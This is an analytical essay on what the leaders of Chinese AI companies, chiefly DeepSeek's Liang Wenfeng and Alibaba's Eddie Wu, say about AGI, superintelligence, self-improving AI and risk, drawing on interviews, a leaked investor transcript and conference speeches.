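# What Chinese AI company leaders say about AGI and superintelligence

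## The companies, the terms and how the statements are read

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. OpenAI and other American companies made it a business goal, and the leaders of several Chinese companies have since declared the same goal. Some of them also speak of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses people in every area. They have made these statements in magazine interviews, at conferences, in letters to staff and in documents for stock market investors. Their views matter well beyond China, partly because several of these companies publish the trained parameters of their models, known as open weights, so that anyone can run or adapt the models.

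### The companies and their leaders

Seven companies account for most of the statements. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun exist to build large AI models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba and ByteDance are internet groups whose large older businesses can pay for AI research.

The companies also differ in how far one person's words commit the firm. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, held 67.4% of it after a late-2026 fundraising round that implied a value of US$86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Of the outsiders who bought in earlier that year, only a state-backed AI fund got voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). So when Liang describes DeepSeek's aims, he comes close to stating company policy. Moonshot has raised money at a valuation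 of US$50 billion and hopes to go public in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax already have public shareholders.

| Company | Leaders | Type and founding year | Present standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive | AI lab out of a hedge fund, 2023 | Implied value of US$86 billion; preparing for a possible share listing in 2027 |
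| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, chief executive; Joe Tsai, chairman | E-commerce and cloud computing group, 1999 | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong; develops the Qwen models |
| Zhipu (also Z.ai and Knowledge Atlas) | Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist; Zhang Peng, chief executive | Model developer out of Tsinghua University, 2019 | Shares trade in Hong Kong; develops the GLM models |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive | Model developer, 2023 | Valuation of US$50 billion; develops the Kimi models |
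| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder and chief executive | Model developer, 2022 | Shares trade in Hong Kong; claims more than 300 million users |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, founder and chief executive | Model developer, 2023 | Develops the Step models for text, sound and images |
| ByteDance | Zhang Yiming, founder; Liang Rubo, chief executive; Wu Yonghui, head of AI research | Social media group, 2012 | Owns Douyin; runs the Doubao chatbot and the Seed research team |

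Outside DeepSeek, it is less clear whom a leader speaks for. *What is AGI*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author has sat in many meetings between Chinese and Western AI experts, warns that company remarks about AGI often reflect personal views because firms often have no shared definition of the term. Tang Jie and Zhang Peng may therefore not mean the same thing when they talk about AGI.

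### What counts as AGI, and what as superintelligence

People who roughly agree on what AGI means still emphasize different things. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), loosely defined AGI as the ability to *learn* any intellectual task that a human can. Eddie Wu of Alibaba defined it in September 2025 as a system with general cognitive abilities at the human level. Alvin Wang Graylin visited Chinese AI companies and officials around a Shanghai conference in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he writes that Chinese labs define AGI more plainly, as "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

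These differences in definition affect every forecast. A system that does much paid office work could fit the description Graylin heard and still fail to learn an unfamiliar subject the way a person would. Two executives could therefore give very different dates for AGI without disagreeing about the technology.

Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, defines general AI differently again. He told Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, that it must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and decide by its own values instead of passively following data. In remarks that Geopolitechs published, he said most people in business who talk about AGI use the word to raise money and attract attention. Zhu is hardly a neutral judge, because he favours a different research route from the large language models these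 companies depend on, and he promotes his own creation, a simulated child called Tong Tong, as the first AGI agent. His suspicion is still worth keeping in mind when reading statements by founders who are about to sell shares.

The important text on superintelligence is Wu's speech of September 2025. Afra, a technology writer whose column ran in the newsletter ChinaTalk, considers it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. Wu's ASI would surpass humans and also improve itself by refining its own models, building the infrastructure for its own retraining and upgrading its own design. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research and training that produce better AI systems. Wu's version requires it, although the general definition of ASI does not, since people could in principle build a superhuman system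 that never altered itself. This requirement makes the question of human control harder to leave out, because the people in charge would have to oversee a system that keeps changing.

### One Chinese term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose". The phrase can therefore describe a machine with something like the range of a human mind, or the large language models that already exist, as opposed to a program that only recognises faces or plays Go.

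The choice of translation can change what a statement appears to mean. In April 2023 the Politburo, the senior leadership body of the Chinese Communist Party, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translated this as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". In the South China Morning Post article *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, Jiang and Feng wrote that the Politburo had concluded that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI". A reader who saw only the newspaper's version could easily believe that the Party had joined a race to build human-level machines. If the translation were "general-purpose AI", a third option Heide lists, the same sentence would look like support for the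 chatbot industry.

Specialists, including those at CSET, disagree about which reading should be the default. The centre's translation of Zhu's interview with Yuan renders the term as "general purpose artificial intelligence", shortened to "general AI". In a note, the translator explains that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. Hannas and Chang think the distinction is a distraction. They told Kuo that their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They also point out that Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularised the English term in the early 2000s, proposed *tongyong rengong zhineng* as the name for the same concept. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he feared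 that people would misread the initials "GAI".

Zhu's own case is evidence against a fixed rule. In the interview that CSET translated, he wants general AI to match the way humans think, and he describes a test for it that draws on tests for human infants. That is much closer to human cognition than to a general-purpose tool, so the translator's default seems to miss his meaning. The cautious translation is better supported for official documents. Kyle Chan finds in his newsletter, High Capacity, that in the few government texts that use the term, it seems to mean something more like general-purpose AI.

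Many company leaders use the English letters "AGI", which makes their meaning easier to determine. MiniMax's *Company Profile* (2026) gives "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" as the company's aim and, within a few lines, "general-purpose foundation models" as the products it sells today. When speakers say "AGI" or mention human-level ability, it is reasonable to assume they mean AGI. When they repeat the Chinese phrase from a government plan, the meaning is unclear unless the rest of the passage clarifies it.

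### Questions to ask of each statement

An interview, a prospectus and a speech at a state conference are hard to compare unless the reader asks the same questions of each. The first question is whether the speaker mentions danger and, if so, what kind.

Control risk is the danger that an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct it. Chinese official texts call this "loss of control". Misuse risk is harm that people do with AI, including cyberattacks, fraud, help with weapons and the production of banned content. Social risk comes from AI that works as its makers intended, for instance when it takes away jobs or concentrates power. Business risk is danger to the company itself, such as losses, lawsuits, sanctions or a shortage of chips. An executive can discuss business risk without conceding that the technology might hurt anyone outside the company.

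The word "safety" alone does not show which of these a speaker means. The Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. Graylin and colleagues report that people close to the regulators told Graylin it means, in practice, security and control of information. He found that the labs mostly treat safety as obeying rules and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities, although some Chinese safety institutes are paying it more attention. So an executive who promises "safe" AI may be promising a model that avoids politically sensitive topics. That falls under misuse risk as defined above and has no bearing on whether the company could stop a system that began resisting correction.

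It then helps to ask what the company does about the danger, and whether the speaker names a budget, a team or a number of staff for safety work. Any company can say that safety is important, but an outsider can at least try to check a figure.

The word "restraint" has two separate uses. Development restraint means slowing, pausing or withholding AI development for safety reasons. Commercial restraint means turning down products, revenue or growth to concentrate on research. According to The Decoder, Liang Wenfeng told investors in 2026 that he put basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit, which is a clear case of commercial restraint. This doesn't commit him to slowing development, and a company that gives up product work for research may even reach AGI sooner. Some decisions that look like caution are neither kind of restraint. Alibaba has kept certain models more closed than its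 rivals keep theirs, and the leaders of Chinese labs described this to Graylin as a business decision.

Lastly, a speaker may justify building AGI by appealing to profit, national goals such as technological independence, scientific curiosity, or several of these. Such reasons are often easier to find than mentions of danger, and the two together show what the speaker thinks the audience wants to hear.

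Here is an invented passage, which no real executive spoke. Suppose that a founder says it to a business magazine:

> "AGI will arrive within five years. We are in no hurry to make money from it. China has followed others for long enough, and somebody has to go to the frontier. Of course safety is very important, and we comply strictly with every regulation. What keeps me awake is whether we can buy enough chips."

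The founder gives a date for AGI but no definition, so we can learn little from the date. He mentions safety without naming a danger. He ties it to regulation, so he may well mean content rules, but the passage doesn't establish that, and it would be wrong to count this as a mention of misuse or control risk. He says nothing about jobs or power. The only worry he admits to is the chips, which are a business risk. He mentions no money or staff for safety. His motive is national. When he says he is "in no hurry", he is postponing revenue, which is commercial restraint, and nothing in the passage suggests that he would delay a model.

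The result could have been different if he had added that the company held back a model for two months because testers could not get it to stop when told. He would then have named a control risk and given an example of development restraint. A two-month delay caused by a lack of chips would not have counted as either.

### Where such a reading can go wrong

The founder in the example may worry deeply about loss of control and not have mentioned it. He had one interview, the magazine chose the questions, and an editor cut the answers. Silence about a risk in a single speech is poor evidence of indifference, but repeated silence before different audiences is stronger evidence, especially when someone has asked directly.

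Company leaders also have a reason to stay quiet that is specific to China. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech, and the authorities then halted the share sale of Ant Group, its financial affiliate. According to Afra, big companies then stopped offering grand visions of the future for a long time, and many founders feared saying the wrong thing in public. That caution may have suppressed talk of both AGI and its dangers. Foreign observers can also read too much into the silence. Geopolitechs notes that some have wondered whether China is hiding a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

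Bold statements call for the same skepticism. ChinaTalk's editor thought Wu seemed sincere about superintelligence. In his introduction to Afra's column, he also pointed out that Alibaba's share price had jumped on its cloud growth and spending plans, which probably explained more of the company's new tone than conviction did.

Most readers outside China depend on translations, which vary even when no one is trying to slant them. ChinaTalk's page on Wu's speech gives two translations of the same sentence, one calling AGI "a certainty" and the other "inevitable". That difference matters little, but the choice between "should" and "must", or "safety" and "security", can matter a good deal, so an argument that rests on one English word needs checking against the original Chinese.

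Leaked remarks are also hard to verify. Comments about competition between the United States and China spread on Chinese social media in 2026, and DeepSeek briefly suspended its fundraising as a result. The Straits Times described them only as "widely attributed" to Liang. The suspension suggests that the company took the leak seriously, but it does not prove that the wording was his. Whoever passed on the notes could have shortened them, sharpened them or left out the question he was answering. Leaks are still worth considering, because they may record a leader saying what he would never say on a stage.

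Lawyers check every line of a share prospectus, and Hong Kong law makes directors liable for untrue statements in it. A chief executive usually faces much less liability for a hopeful forecast in a keynote, so a prospectus is the better source for facts about the business. It is a weaker guide to what the founder fears, because a company protects itself by listing everything that might cost investors money, and a paragraph on the dangers of AI may come more from its lawyers than from its founder. One unprompted sentence about the same danger in an interview can be better evidence that the founder has thought about it.

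## Liang Wenfeng's interviews and leaked investor meeting

Liang Wenfeng seldom speaks in public, and most of what outsiders know about his thinking comes from three long conversations. The Chinese business publication Waves (暗涌) interviewed him in May 2023, when he had just set up DeepSeek. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili 于丽丽, 2023) describes this as his first public interview in more than a decade in business. Waves interviewed him again in July 2024, after DeepSeek's cheap V2 model had started a price war among Chinese AI companies. The third conversation was a private meeting with investors in May 2026, which lasted nearly four hours and was later leaked.

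| | Waves, May 2023 | Waves, July 2024 | Investor meeting, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main reason for pursuing AGI | Curiosity | Reaching the technical frontier | Usefulness to people, and a very large business opportunity |
| Time to AGI | No date | "two, five, or ten years" | No date; an unsolved research problem comes first |
| Outside money | Looking for funders | No plans to raise any | First round, of about 50 billion yuan |
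| Dangers of AGI | None, beyond a wish that a few companies not monopolise it | None | None |

### How the transcript got out

On 18 June, Liu (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* about a "four-hour meeting" that had become something of a legend among investors. The host had asked attendees not to share recordings or figures, such as the number of chips DeepSeek owned. But in late July, a PDF of the purported transcript spread across the Chinese internet. DeepSeek did not officially confirm that it was authentic, according to Feng (2026) in the South China Morning Post.

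Several versions of the leaked meeting transcript now exist. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, published a bilingual text that an AI model translated and an editor revised. The Chinese text came from a 23 July post whose compilers said they had only lightly edited the conversation. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, translated thirteen selected questions and answers into English and withheld the rest, partly because some of it was sensitive. Linas, who writes a finance and technology newsletter, used an English transcription of the audio and checked it against the Chinese text.

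The meeting almost certainly took place, and the transcript probably gives the substance of what Liang said. Individual words are much less reliable. In The Low Down's version, an investor asks about catching up with the "MILES/office level" in coding, and a note explains that Miles is DeepSeek's own training software. The question makes far more sense if the investor said "Mythos" and "Opus", models from the American company Anthropic.

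Another probable slip is in an investor's question about whether DeepSeek will "also build general intelligence" once it has solved a certain learning problem. The investor probably meant *embodied* intelligence, which is AI that acts in the physical world. The question is strange as written, because DeepSeek exists to build AGI. Liang answers that doing this by hand would be tiring, labour-intensive and poor value, and he says much the same about robots elsewhere in the transcript. A reader who relies on this passage alone could get the order of his plan wrong.

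Days after the remarks went viral, DeepSeek verbally told prospective investors in its second round that it was pausing fundraising, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly furious and pushed back plans to list the company's shares. DeepSeek has since reportedly raised about 100 billion yuan (US$15 billion) in a new round and is again preparing for a possible listing. Liang's stake has fallen from 81.65% in June to 67.4%, according to Hindustan Times.

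### The route to AGI

In 2023 Liang gave little justification for pursuing AGI. He said it was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next, so the question was how to do it, not why. He conjectured that human thinking might be a process of weaving language in the head, and that if so, human-like AGI could grow out of large language models. He wanted to find out whether that was true.

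By 2026 Liang also had an economic argument. He told the investors that AI might eventually account for about a tenth of GDP, and that with so much money at stake, a company should worry about whether it can build AGI before it worries about its share of the proceeds. He compared the businesses available today to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon.

Liang conceded that people define AGI differently but said this needn't stop anyone from aiming at it. Late in the meeting, he gave a working definition of his own. Leaving robots aside, he wants AGI to be able to build the next version of the model. His definition thus includes self-improvement, which Eddie Wu of Alibaba treats as a mark of superintelligence, the stage after AGI.

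The plan proceeds in steps, each building on the earlier ones. Language models came first. Next came chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and this let models solve harder problems. In 2026 the industry was working on agents, which carry out tasks over many actions. Liang expects agents to reach a ceiling, as chain of thought did. He said chain of thought took models past the best humans at competition mathematics but did not produce AGI.

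He thinks the missing ability is continual learning, which means learning from experience after training has finished. He claimed that today's AI already does better than people when given complete context and instructions, but nobody can supply complete context. He gave the example of a new employee, who spends two months getting to know a company and then understands what "ask Xiao Wang to come over" means. An AI system has to be told who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where he sits and how to approach him. A system that could spend the same two months learning could replace the employee.

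Liang expects continual learning to lead to self-improvement. A model that learns continually could do everything people can do, including AI research, and so could develop its own successor. He calls this point the "singularity" out of habit, but he told the investors that there is no critical point at which progress suddenly jumps. He still described the process as non-linear, because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He said DeepSeek had already begun to work this way, judging its next model first by whether it helped the company's own developers and second by whether customers liked it.

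Liang puts robots last because building embodied intelligence now would take huge amounts of data and manual work. After self-improvement, the models could do most of that work themselves. He still sees embodiment as DeepSeek's likely end point, because ordinary people need food, housing and care more than they need a computer.

For the same reason, he leaves out world models, which are systems that learn to simulate how an environment behaves, as well as video and 3D generation. He thinks none of these raises the upper limit of intelligence at the present stage, although he grants that video is a good business. He treats the ability to handle images and sound as a component, like web search. A system that lacks it can't do some tasks, but the learning method works without it. This is a change from a 2024 interview, in which he named DeepSeek's three main bets as mathematics and code, multimodality,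 and natural language itself. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of that interview, he says that engagement with the real human world might be a requirement for AGI.

Liang said products can wait because they become outdated too quickly. If DeepSeek had spent the previous six months on a business plan, he said, it would have come up with advertising and online shopping inside a chatbot, and the market would already have moved on. He described chatbots and paid access for developers as by-products of DeepSeek's work toward AGI.

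### Where the argument is thin

When an investor asked Liang why continual learning, the largest gap, was so difficult, he said that nobody in the world, including DeepSeek, had found a method that really works. He compared the research to a lucky dip, saying that anyone could try and he couldn't predict who would succeed. He also hadn't worked out which business model would suit China. Asked in writing how long AGI would take, he gave no date. He said that Chinese models might match foreign ones within a year or two, but that this would not be AGI.

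Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek would *certainly* achieve AGI as long as its team stayed together. He said a setback could delay the project, perhaps by a year, but could not make it fail. This certainty is odd because, by his own account, nobody knows how to solve the problem. A stable team is a good reason to expect steady work, but it can't guarantee a solution.

Liang's argument that continual learning leads to self-improvement is also weaker than he makes it sound. A model could learn every name and habit in an office and still be unable to invent a better model. When an investor asked whether research taste would still matter once AI could improve itself, Liang said that AI already had perfectly good taste and offered its essays as evidence. But writing a decent essay doesn't show that a model can choose a good research direction. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's best-known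 invention, a way of cutting the memory its models need, began with one young researcher's idea and took a team months to get working.

Liang said this order is comfortable, partly justifying it on the grounds that each step requires little that is new and nobody has to work overtime. Those are sensible reasons for choosing what to try first, but they have no bearing on whether the order is correct. He acknowledged that other companies judge the matter differently.

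Liang also discussed computing power, putting DeepSeek's stock at roughly 20,000 chips of Nvidia's H-series class. He said the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, more than ten times as many as the largest Chinese ones. Training a model that size, he said, would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, not counting the chips needed for research experiments. Linas cautions that all the numbers in the transcript are Liang's own and unaudited. Liang says at one point that resources are no problem and at another that they are the biggest bottleneck. If self-improving AI turns out to need many large experiments, resources would be the bottleneck, and DeepSeek could know how to build it but lack the chips to do so.

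### How the philosophy runs the company

Liang's rule of thumb is that DeepSeek's staff spend at most about half their time on work the company has agreed to do together, such as releasing a new model. They can spend the rest on whatever research interests them, and overtime is rare because he thinks people can't explore ideas under pressure. He had already said in 2023 that innovation needs as little management as possible, and in 2024 that anyone on the team could use the training chips without approval.

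This freedom has limits. By May 2026 Liang was introducing departments, some with a proper hierarchy, because the company had grown too large to get things done without them. Few researchers would choose to label data out of curiosity, but Liang said about half of his core researchers were doing it because DeepSeek could not afford to buy high-quality labels on the scale that American companies do.

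DeepSeek gives much product work a low priority. When its R1 model brought a surge of users in early 2025, Liang did not try to build a super-app around them, and at one point he considered shutting down the consumer products. DeepSeek also ranks specialised agents for finance or medicine below a general agent. Coding agents are the exception because, according to *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026), they improve both DeepSeek's products and its research. Liang also said that hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things with confidence, was not a priority. He called it a product problem that better training could reduce.

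Liang's reasons for releasing open weights have shifted. In 2023 he wanted small developers to have cheap access, so that the technology would not end up in the hands of a few. In 2024 he called openness a cultural matter that earned respect and attracted talent. In 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep even its strongest models open because he saw no clear benefit in closing them. He also said the company would help rivals who had trouble reproducing its work.

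DeepSeek can afford to release its models openly because of how Liang sets prices. It charges developers enough to recover the cost of its hardware in about ten months. Liang estimates that an Nvidia chip lasts around five years, so the hardware brings in roughly six times what it cost, before electricity and other running costs. Rivals can host the same open models, but he believes none of them can do it cheaply enough to undercut DeepSeek. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold return, rivals could undercut it, and releasing open weights would then hurt its business.

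Liang said the company charges less than the market would bear. Demand hardly responds to price at this level, he said, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue. When the company cut one model's price to a quarter of the original, staff cheered in the company chat. Still, one investor in the meeting remarked that recovering the cost in ten months was too profitable, and a sixfold return makes it hard to call the pricing a sacrifice.

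Liang thought DeepSeek could bring in several hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 if demand kept growing and he could buy enough chips. The Information's *Deepseek* page reports revenue of about US$70.7 million for the first seven months of the year, roughly ten times the figure for all of 2025. At that average rate, revenue for the year would be about US$120 million, so monthly revenue would have to rise sharply to reach the sum he mentioned.

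### What he means by restraint

Liang repeatedly used the word "restraint" (克制) in the meeting. He applied it to giving models away, charging less than he could, leaving other companies to fight over users and keeping out of other people's markets, rather than to slowing AI down. He argued that a company that aims to take 5% of the world's GDP will lose to one that is content with 1%, because everyone else has a reason to resist the greedier company. He called restraint a strategy and said it raised DeepSeek's chances of achieving AGI.

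That restraint is only commercial. He wanted development to go faster. He hoped to spend the new money on chips as quickly as he could find them at a reasonable price, ideally all of it within six months. Lack of computing power was the only thing that kept DeepSeek from training larger models. He said the company was one to two years behind the United States, with about a twentieth of the computing power, and he wanted to cut the gap to six months or even three. He does not describe any result that would make DeepSeek hold a model back.

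### The dangers that never come up

ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours. The fullest Chinese transcript in circulation supports this. Liang does not mention losing control of a system or people misusing one, and he names no safety team or budget. The risks he discusses are business risks, and the greatest he can think of is that his staff might leave. He says that AI with continual learning could replace human workers, which many people would consider a danger, but he describes this only as the sign that the technology works.

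The transcript has gaps where the audio failed, so it may be missing a brief remark. At least part of a longer discussion would probably appear.

Liang's questioners are partly to blame for his silence on what might go wrong with a machine that designs its own successor, because none of them asked about it in three conversations over three years. The Waves interviewer didn't raise it in 2023 or 2024, and the investors asked instead about chips, data, rivals, profits and the eventual share listing. His silence is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it first appears. But he brought up self-improving AI himself and explained it at some length without mentioning human oversight, though that was an obvious moment to do so.

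In 2023 Liang remarked on a few people and companies monopolising the technology, which is the closest he comes to naming a harm. Cheap open models partly address this social risk. By 2026 he had turned the idea into a business forecast that nobody can monopolise AI, because competitors who want less will always appear.

In its introduction to the 2024 interview, ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions only exploring AGI with curiosity and leaves out safety, competition and the stakes for humanity.

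Others at DeepSeek have reportedly said more. Chen Deli, a researcher there, reportedly told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was hopeful about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, especially on jobs. DeepSeek's paper on R1 in *Nature* reportedly includes a safety evaluation that covers harmful answers and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Both descriptions still need checking against the speech and the paper. If they are right, Chen was talking about social risk and the safety evaluation deals mainly with misuse. Neither would explain how to control a system that improves itself, which Liang's plan also leaves out.

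Liang had a prominent opportunity to address that gap in September 2026, when the United Nations Security Council invited DeepSeek to make a statement on the risks of AI. He did not plan to attend, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*. Liang fits a pattern described in the same article: the heads of China's leading AI developers have rarely spoken in public about systems that might deceive people or escape control.

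### From curiosity to a "historic mission"

Liang barely mentioned China in the reasons he gave in 2023. Asked why he wanted to do research, he talked about curiosity. When discussing hiring, he did say that China had plenty of suitable researchers and that DeepSeek had no need to recruit abroad.

A year later, Liang focused on China's role. He told Waves that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions and that China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding". He thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, and that somebody in China had to be at the frontier. He also said that bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. His argument was patriotic, but he credited the field's progress to generations of work by a Western-led technical community and wanted China to add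 to it.

In 2026 he was more concerned with industry. He expected China to produce more AI than anyone else and sell it more cheaply, as it does with many other goods. Discussing Chinese chips, he spoke of a "historic mission" to disprove the widespread belief that their software is too poor to be useful. ChinaTalk thinks he has more or less settled into the role of national champion without wanting to make a show of it.

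The change has several possible causes, and the transcript doesn't show which ones apply. American export controls had made chips his main practical difficulty. He had met Chinese leaders since the second interview. His new investors included the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, although it contributed only 1 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised, while Liang himself contributed 20 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). He may also have meant what he said in 2023 and not been asked about China.

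Liang's chip purchases are better evidence of his aims than the words he uses. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Liang considered these equal to only about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips and too few to train his next generation of models. He told the investors that DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant" chips and needed Huawei's less than the big internet companies did. He was buying Huawei's chips mainly to help the company improve the software that other Chinese developers would use.

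## Alibaba's conference speeches on superintelligence

Eddie Wu (吴泳铭) has made his boldest claims about AI at the annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, where Alibaba Cloud presents new products to customers and developers. He gave the keynote there each September from 2024 to 2026, and repeated part of the 2025 speech at Wuzhen that November. Investors also pay attention, and Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 5.1% on the day of the 2026 keynote, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). The keynotes are good evidence of the future Alibaba wants to sell, but Wu has little reason to share his doubts with this audience.

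### How AGI became "inevitable"

Wu (2024) told the conference that the world was still in the "early stages of the AGI transformation". He said that "true AGI" would need models with broader knowledge and more complex reasoning, and that keeping up with the best would cost billions or even tens of billions of US dollars. He didn't mention superintelligence. He mainly argued that generative AI would go beyond the smartphone, take over the digital world and change the physical one through cars and robots.

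A year later, in the speech transcribed in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and that AI would go on from there to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He no longer listed what AGI still lacked. He wanted AGI to free people from 80% of routine work, and said ASI would create "super scientists" to work on medicine, energy, the climate and interstellar travel.

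Wu called AGI "inevitable" because of how fast AI was advancing and how much money was going into it. He said that AI had gone from high-school to PhD level in about three years, and that the world's use of tokens, the small units of data that models read and produce, was doubling every two to three months. He also said that investment in AI would exceed US$4 trillion over the next five years. These trends make better models likely, but they don't make AGI certain, because investors are spending in the hope of success and could be wrong.

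Wu's measures of progress are also unreliable. In 2024 he said that models were comparable in mathematics to winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours. In 2025 he cited gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That is a far lower standard, so the 2024 claim was almost certainly inflated.

### The three-stage roadmap

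Wu divided the path to ASI into three stages, in which AI learns from humans, assists them and then surpasses them. He said the world was in the second stage and named two conditions for reaching the third.

| Step | What Wu expects | Support he offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from humans | Models absorb the knowledge that people have put online, and learn to converse and reason | Results such as the Olympiad gold medals |
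| Assisting humans | Agents break a goal into tasks and use software, devices and their own code to complete them | Models can already use tools and write programs |
| Surpassing humans: raw data | AI studies the physical world directly, without relying on human summaries | Self-driving cars, and an imagined AI car designer |
| Surpassing humans: self-learning | Models improve their own training systems, data and architecture | A prediction that wider use and more data will make them able to |
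| Arrival of ASI | Countless rounds of feedback add up to intelligence beyond people | None |

Models already do what the first two stages describe, to some extent. Wu reasoned, plausibly, that current agents mostly handle short, standard tasks, and that longer tasks will require agents that can write and test software by themselves. He then claimed that such agents could in theory solve infinitely complex problems. This doesn't follow, since many hard problems depend on a slow experiment or a political decision rather than code.

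In arguing for raw data, Wu fairly observed that AI has advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and programming, where people had already put the knowledge into text. In most other fields, models have only what somebody chose to write down. Wu gave the example of a car company planning next year's product from customer surveys and meetings. He said an AI with access to all the underlying data on the vehicle could design a far better car than any human team, though he didn't explain how. Such data might reveal a weak part, but it can't easily show what buyers will want from a car that doesn't exist yet.

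Self-driving is a better example, but it doesn't show that raw data leads to patterns beyond human understanding. Engineers used to write rules for each situation on the road, whereas newer systems learn directly from sensor data. Wu had said in 2024 that these systems learn from huge amounts of visual data on human driving. Even if they drive better than most people, as he claimed, they learned from humans, which is his first stage.

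Self-learning has the least support. Wu predicted that every interaction would slightly adjust the model, but he gave no method for this. Eight months later, Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that nobody in the world had found one. Even with a method, a model could learn bad habits from feedback, or its gains could shrink with each round. Wu assumed that the gains would accumulate until they crossed a "singularity", after which technology would advance at unimaginable speed.

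Wu was more cautious at the government-backed World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) contains an edited transcript of his speech. Wu kept the three stages but now described the second as the transition to AGI, and said that it had only just begun. Zhang's summary called AGI "a present reality", which overstates what Wu said. In September, Wu had described the path to ASI as "becoming clearer before our eyes", but in Wuzhen he said that ASI "remains far in the future".

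Wu's descriptions of the path as clear and as long are consistent, and the difference in emphasis may reflect the audience. At Wuzhen he began with the State Council's plan for spreading AI through the economy and said he was confident that China would meet its 2035 goal. He also spoke at length about making AI useful to elderly and disabled people. At Apsara in September 2026, he again said that the path to ASI was gradually becoming clear, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里巴巴发布号称性能最强AI晶片 加码数据中心建设* (2026).

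### A month of self-improvement

By then Alibaba claimed progress on the second condition. Wu presented recursive self-improvement as the specific route to ASI, according to *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026). Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on the Qwen language models, gave the details.

According to Liu, as reported in NetEase's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), the flagship model Qwen3.8-Max searched internal test logs and user feedback for its own weaknesses. It then built a process for generating training data, designed experiments and diagnosed errors. Data that proved useful on small models went into training the large one. The cycle ran for more than a month and completed 33 "effective" rounds. The updated model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests of AI ability, rose from 40 to 45.

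It is unclear from the word "effective" how many other rounds failed. Liu also credited the higher score to self-improvement combined with post-training, the training a model receives after its initial training on a large body of data. To find out how much self-improvement contributed, Alibaba would need to give a second copy of the model only the post-training and compare the two scores.

Accounts differ on how much people took part. Alibaba called the runs "fully automated" in the press release that LiveNews.co.nz published as *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), and 李 wrote that humans had "zero participation". But Khaleej Times reported Wu as saying the models did this work with limited human involvement. Both descriptions could be accurate if engineers set up the process and chose its goal, then left it to run for a month. "Limited human involvement" is the safer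 description of the project as a whole, because the public accounts don't show who handled the post-training or decided that the result was good enough.

The runs also fall short of the self-redesign that Wu described in 2025, because the month-long process worked only on data. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs a smaller model to an Alibaba chip it hadn't encountered before, and Liu said this raised output by 96%. That makes a finished model cheaper to run but doesn't train a better one. Neither test meets Wu's other condition, the use of raw data from the physical world, because logs and user feedback record how people use software.

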